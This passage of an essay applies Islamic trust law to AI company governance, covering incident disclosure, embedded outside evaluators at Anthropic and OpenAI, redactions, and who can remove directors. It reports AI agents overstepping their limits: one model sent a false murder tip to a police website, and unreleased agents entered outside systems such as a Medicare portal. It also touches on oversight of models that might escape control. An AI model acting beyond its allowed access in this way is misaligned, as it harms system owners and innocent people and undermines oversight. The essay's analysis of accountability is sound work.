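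OpenAI has a rule that partly addresses this. When Delaware's attorney general allowed the company to reorganise in October 2025, one condition was that directors consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. This goes further than most company law but is hard to check, because a director worried about the share price can always give another reason for her vote. Muhammad's test was easier to check because it concerned what the collector had received, which anyone could see. A rule that directors who vote on safety may not own shares would be similarly easy to check.

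### Telling people what happened

Muhammad questioned the collector without waiting for a complaint. The guardian in verse 4:6 must call witnesses when he hands over an orphan's property, and a person who ends up with someone else's property by accident may have to tell the owner before the owner asks. These rules suggest that an AI company whose agent has entered a stranger's computer system should report what the agent did and when, what it read or changed, and whether it could happen again.

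In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm, but a false tip about a murder could send detectives after an innocent person. Fortune (2026) reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that its models had taken other unintended actions, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

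How serious the delay was depends on when Anthropic found out. Once it knew, even the most lenient rule for accidental holders would not excuse weeks of silence. For the time before it knew, the charge would be neglect (taqsir), but there is no settled custom on how soon a company should read its agents' records. A company that runs agents on other people's websites could reasonably be expected to check within days. OpenAI was also months late in detecting its own critical incidents.

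The company should have told the police department first, because the police could have found out whether anyone had acted on the tip. If the tip named a suspect, that person also had a strong claim to know. A public authority should receive such reports too, since it can notice patterns that the victim of a single incident cannot. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office. But the act defines such incidents narrowly, and a false tip that harmed nobody would probably not qualify. The act also doesn't require the company to tell the victim.

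A company has this duty of disclosure even if it is not treated as a public trustee. Anyone whose tool has damaged a neighbour's property, or may have damaged it, has good reason to tell the neighbour. A company also owes its customers and the public honesty about what it sells. In a well-known hadith, Muhammad put his hand into a heap of grain at a market and found it damp underneath. The seller said rain had fallen on it, and Muhammad asked why he had not put the wet grain on top, where people could see it.

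Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a borderline case. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with a private version that outside evaluators read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The evaluators calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

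The public statement was not false, since 1.97 is below 2, but it made the matter sound more settled than Anthropic thought it was. Anthropic's doubt corresponds to the damp grain. The figure mattered because faster research could produce more dangerous models before safeguards are ready. The evaluators' *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. In Anthropic's favour, it had given the private version to people who were free to publish this disagreement.

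Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Trust law supports the first reason, since a depositary who tells a thief where he keeps a deposit has to pay for the theft. The second reason mainly protects the company. A merchant may keep his own trade secrets, but if he manages someone else's capital, he must account for it even if a competitor might find the accounts useful. He could show them to a judge in confidence. An AI company could likewise give a public authority the information it cannot safely publish.

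### Letting someone else look

An account is worth little if the person giving it controls all the evidence. Muhammad questioned his own collector. Umar reportedly recorded what his governors owned when he appointed them and sent a trusted companion to investigate complaints against them. In later centuries, market inspectors checked traders' weights and measures. None of them needed permission from the people they were checking, but outside evaluators at AI companies do, and the terms of that permission determine how far they can serve as inspectors.

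In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. It announced on 15 October that it had begun to do so for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of METR's staff received company equipment and a place to work. A month later, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the three arrangements whose published terms are most detailed.

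| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's, including internal tools | A handful of models, selected safety tests and past transcripts; OpenAI decides on further requests | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto a report | Transluce writes its own report but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Two reports; they may use what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
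| Redaction | Anthropic may remove any non-public information | OpenAI may ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| End | At Anthropic's discretion, according to one critic | After six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 | After four months |

All three assessors may tell the public when redactions affect their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as an essential part of its agreement. The right protects readers by letting them trust the rest less when they know something is missing, but it does not give them the missing evidence.

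METR's first large assessment at Anthropic examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. That aim may serve the public, if a faster race is more dangerous, and it certainly serves Anthropic. An outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic made a particular deletion for the public's benefit or its own.

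*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, yet the company removed nothing. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that under the newer terms Anthropic could not block METR's reports, but it removed a great deal. This is probably because the earlier reviewers had read only one internal report, while METR later saw much more secret material. Wider access does not by itself give the public a fuller account, because the company has more to remove.

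Anthropic also influenced what METR examined. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, perhaps for a good practical reason. Still, letting a guardian choose which part of an orphan's property the witnesses leave uncounted would defeat the purpose of having witnesses.

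Gyges (2026), the critic in the table, wrote *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* in September, before Anthropic announced the terms. Gyges argued that METR had too few staff, was socially too close to the people it would be checking, and had no authority that Anthropic could not take away. A bank cannot remove the supervisors whom regulators place inside it, so Dario Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to those supervisors fails on the last point. Gyges's argument about independence is less persuasive in hindsight, since METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold and told readers how much the company had deleted. Bot Mutiny notes that METR itself acknowledges it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

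The hadith about gifts applies to inspectors too. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Muhammad's test does not settle the matter, because a talented researcher who stayed at home might also have received an offer, but disclosing it was right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. An assessor is in a worse position to report bad news about a company that might buy it, even if the assessor behaves impeccably.

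At OpenAI, the assessors' access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it is not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can appeal disagreements about access or redactions to the company's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee, which will also receive the complete report, is a better recipient than the managers under review, but it is still part of OpenAI's structure. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and may choose what to investigate within it.

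The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters because the agents that got loose during 2026 included models that OpenAI had not released, such as the one that entered the Medicare portal. If Transluce found that an internal model was likely to do something similar, it could tell the Foundation's committee but not Services Australia.

On 12 September, after Anthropic's pledge, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot as something nobody forced OpenAI to do, but does not think it keeps Altman's promise. He concedes that it may satisfy a separate commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent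 evaluators.

Verse 5:1 tells believers to fulfil their agreements, but a one-sided promise is not quite an agreement. Most classical jurists thought a person ought to keep such a promise but that a judge could not make him. Many Malikis would enforce it if someone had spent money relying on it. An evaluator that had hired staff because of Altman's statement might therefore have a claim under Maliki law, while the public could be disappointed but would have no claim. OpenAI could still keep the promise in the fuller assessment it plans for 2027.

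Even with perfect access, auditors would still need a way to assess risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make standardised, verifiable claims about risk, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She wants the evidence itself to be public so that researchers can develop standards. An Islamic bank's auditor can at least check a car sale against the rule that the bank must own the car before selling it. An evaluator who writes that a model's risk is low is making a judgment, and if the company has removed the evidence, readers can only decide whether to trust the evaluator.

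Cotra's argument and Anthropic's worry about malicious actors are compatible up to a point. A company could publish test results and reasoning but withhold instructions that would help an attacker, while a public body could see everything. Under the strong claim, the important change would be that the company no longer makes the final decision on redactions, just as a trustee may ask a judge to keep part of his accounts private but may not decide the request himself.

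### Who can dismiss whom

Al-Marghinani ruled that a judge may remove an untrustworthy waqf administrator for the sake of the poor, regardless of the deed's terms. Applied to an AI company, this ruling would require that someone outside the company be able to remove its leaders when they betray its purpose, on behalf of people who have no power over it.

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Such a company makes profits for its shareholders but also states a public purpose. Its directors must balance that purpose, the shareholders' financial interests, and the interests of people the company materially affects. The hospital in the imaginary case is clearly among these people. But under the statute, directors owe them no duty, and only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance. To sue, shareholders need at least 2 percent of the shares or,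 if the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The outside fund that owned 2 percent of the imaginary company could therefore sue, but the hospital could not.

Anthropic also set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described it in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and hold a special class of shares. These shares let them elect and remove some of the directors, a number that rises in stages to a majority of the board. The trustees choose their own successors. They cannot dismiss Amodei as chief executive directly, but a board with a majority of their appointees can.

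The trust resembles a waqf because its trustees serve a stated purpose and own none of what they control, but others can undo it more easily. Most Sunni jurists held that a founder cannot revoke a completed waqf, though Abu Hanifa generally allowed it. A sufficiently large majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, a safeguard the company justified on the grounds that the design is experimental. Anthropic and some groups of long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust's terms. Users and people whom a model might harm have no such right, so nobody in the position of al-Marghinani's poor can bring a trustee's failure before a judge.

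The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It owned roughly a quarter of the company when the present structure took effect in October 2025, but its control over the board does not depend on the size of that stake. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors. At the start, nearly all of them also sat on the company's board, so the people who could dismiss the company's directors were mostly those same directors. The attorneys general required OpenAI to reduce the overlap, though only slightly. Al-Marghinani was suspicious of a very similar arrangement, in which the founder of a waqf supervised himself.

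OpenAI also provides the best-known example of a failed removal. In November 2023 its board, then the nonprofit's, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. Whether or not the board was right about him, it had full legal authority to dismiss him but could not make the decision last. Anthropic's trustees could face the same difficulty if employees and investors sided with management.

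OpenAI is nonetheless more open to outside enforcement in one respect. The Foundation is a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise it and can go to court if it abandons its purpose. They also secured written commitments from OpenAI in 2025. They are the closest thing either company has to al-Marghinani's judge, since Anthropic has no controlling charity for them to supervise. But an attorney general decides whether to act, and a hospital abroad that wrote to one might never get an answer, whereas the old grievance courts existed to hear complaints from people whom officials had wronged.

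### Asking the people affected

An inspector acting for the public has to know what the public wants checked, and the Qur'an praises people who settle their affairs by consultation. In the United Kingdom, twelve Muslim women took part in workshops about the values that AI should reflect. The workshops used co-design, in which participants help to shape a system or a set of principles instead of commenting on a finished one.

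A workshop with twelve British Muslim women can bring up problems that engineers have missed. If the twelve were a random sample, and one British Muslim woman in five had a certain worry, there would be a 93 percent chance that at least one participant shared it. But a group this small cannot show how common a view is. Even in a random sample, if nine of the twelve preferred one rule to another, the real share of support could be from about 43 to 95 percent. People who come to a workshop are seldom a random sample, and a group of women in one country cannot represent Muslim men or a Muslim in Jakarta who asks a chatbot about prayer.

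The workshops are therefore more useful for finding questions than for settling them. Evaluators could test a model on the worries the women raised, then survey a much larger group to learn how widely people share them. Neither step would give the participants any authority over an AI company, which could listen carefully to all twelve and still release the model they objected to.

### The duties and present practice

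The last column of the table shows whether each duty follows from the weak claim or needs the strong one. Ordinary contracts and statutes also enforce some of the duties that follow from the weak claim.

| Duty | Source | Owed to | Present practice | Gap | Claim needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take no private gain from the position | The hadith of Ibn al-Lutbiyya | Whoever granted the position and, on the strong claim, the people at risk | OpenAI's directors must disregard shareholders' returns on safety questions; Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake | Directors who own shares can still profit from a risky release | Weak for the duty; strong for outsiders to enforce it |
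| Tell the owner when an agent enters a system | Rules on property held without appointment | The owner of the system | Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed incidents, some of them months later | Victims may hear late or depend on the company to look | Weak |
| Describe dangers honestly | The hadith of the damp grain | Customers and the public | Anthropic publishes risk reports | The public version may leave out doubts that the private one contains | Weak |
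| Keep promises of access | Verse 5:1 | Whoever received the promise | OpenAI has begun limited pilots | Access falls short of what Altman promised | Weak |
| Submit to inspection | Muhammad's questioning of the collector | A public body acting for the people at risk | Evaluators work inside both companies by agreement | The companies control much of the scope and the redactions | Strong |
| Accept removal for betraying the trust | Al-Marghinani's ruling on the waqf | The people at risk, through a judge | Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation can remove directors | People at risk cannot start the process | Strong |
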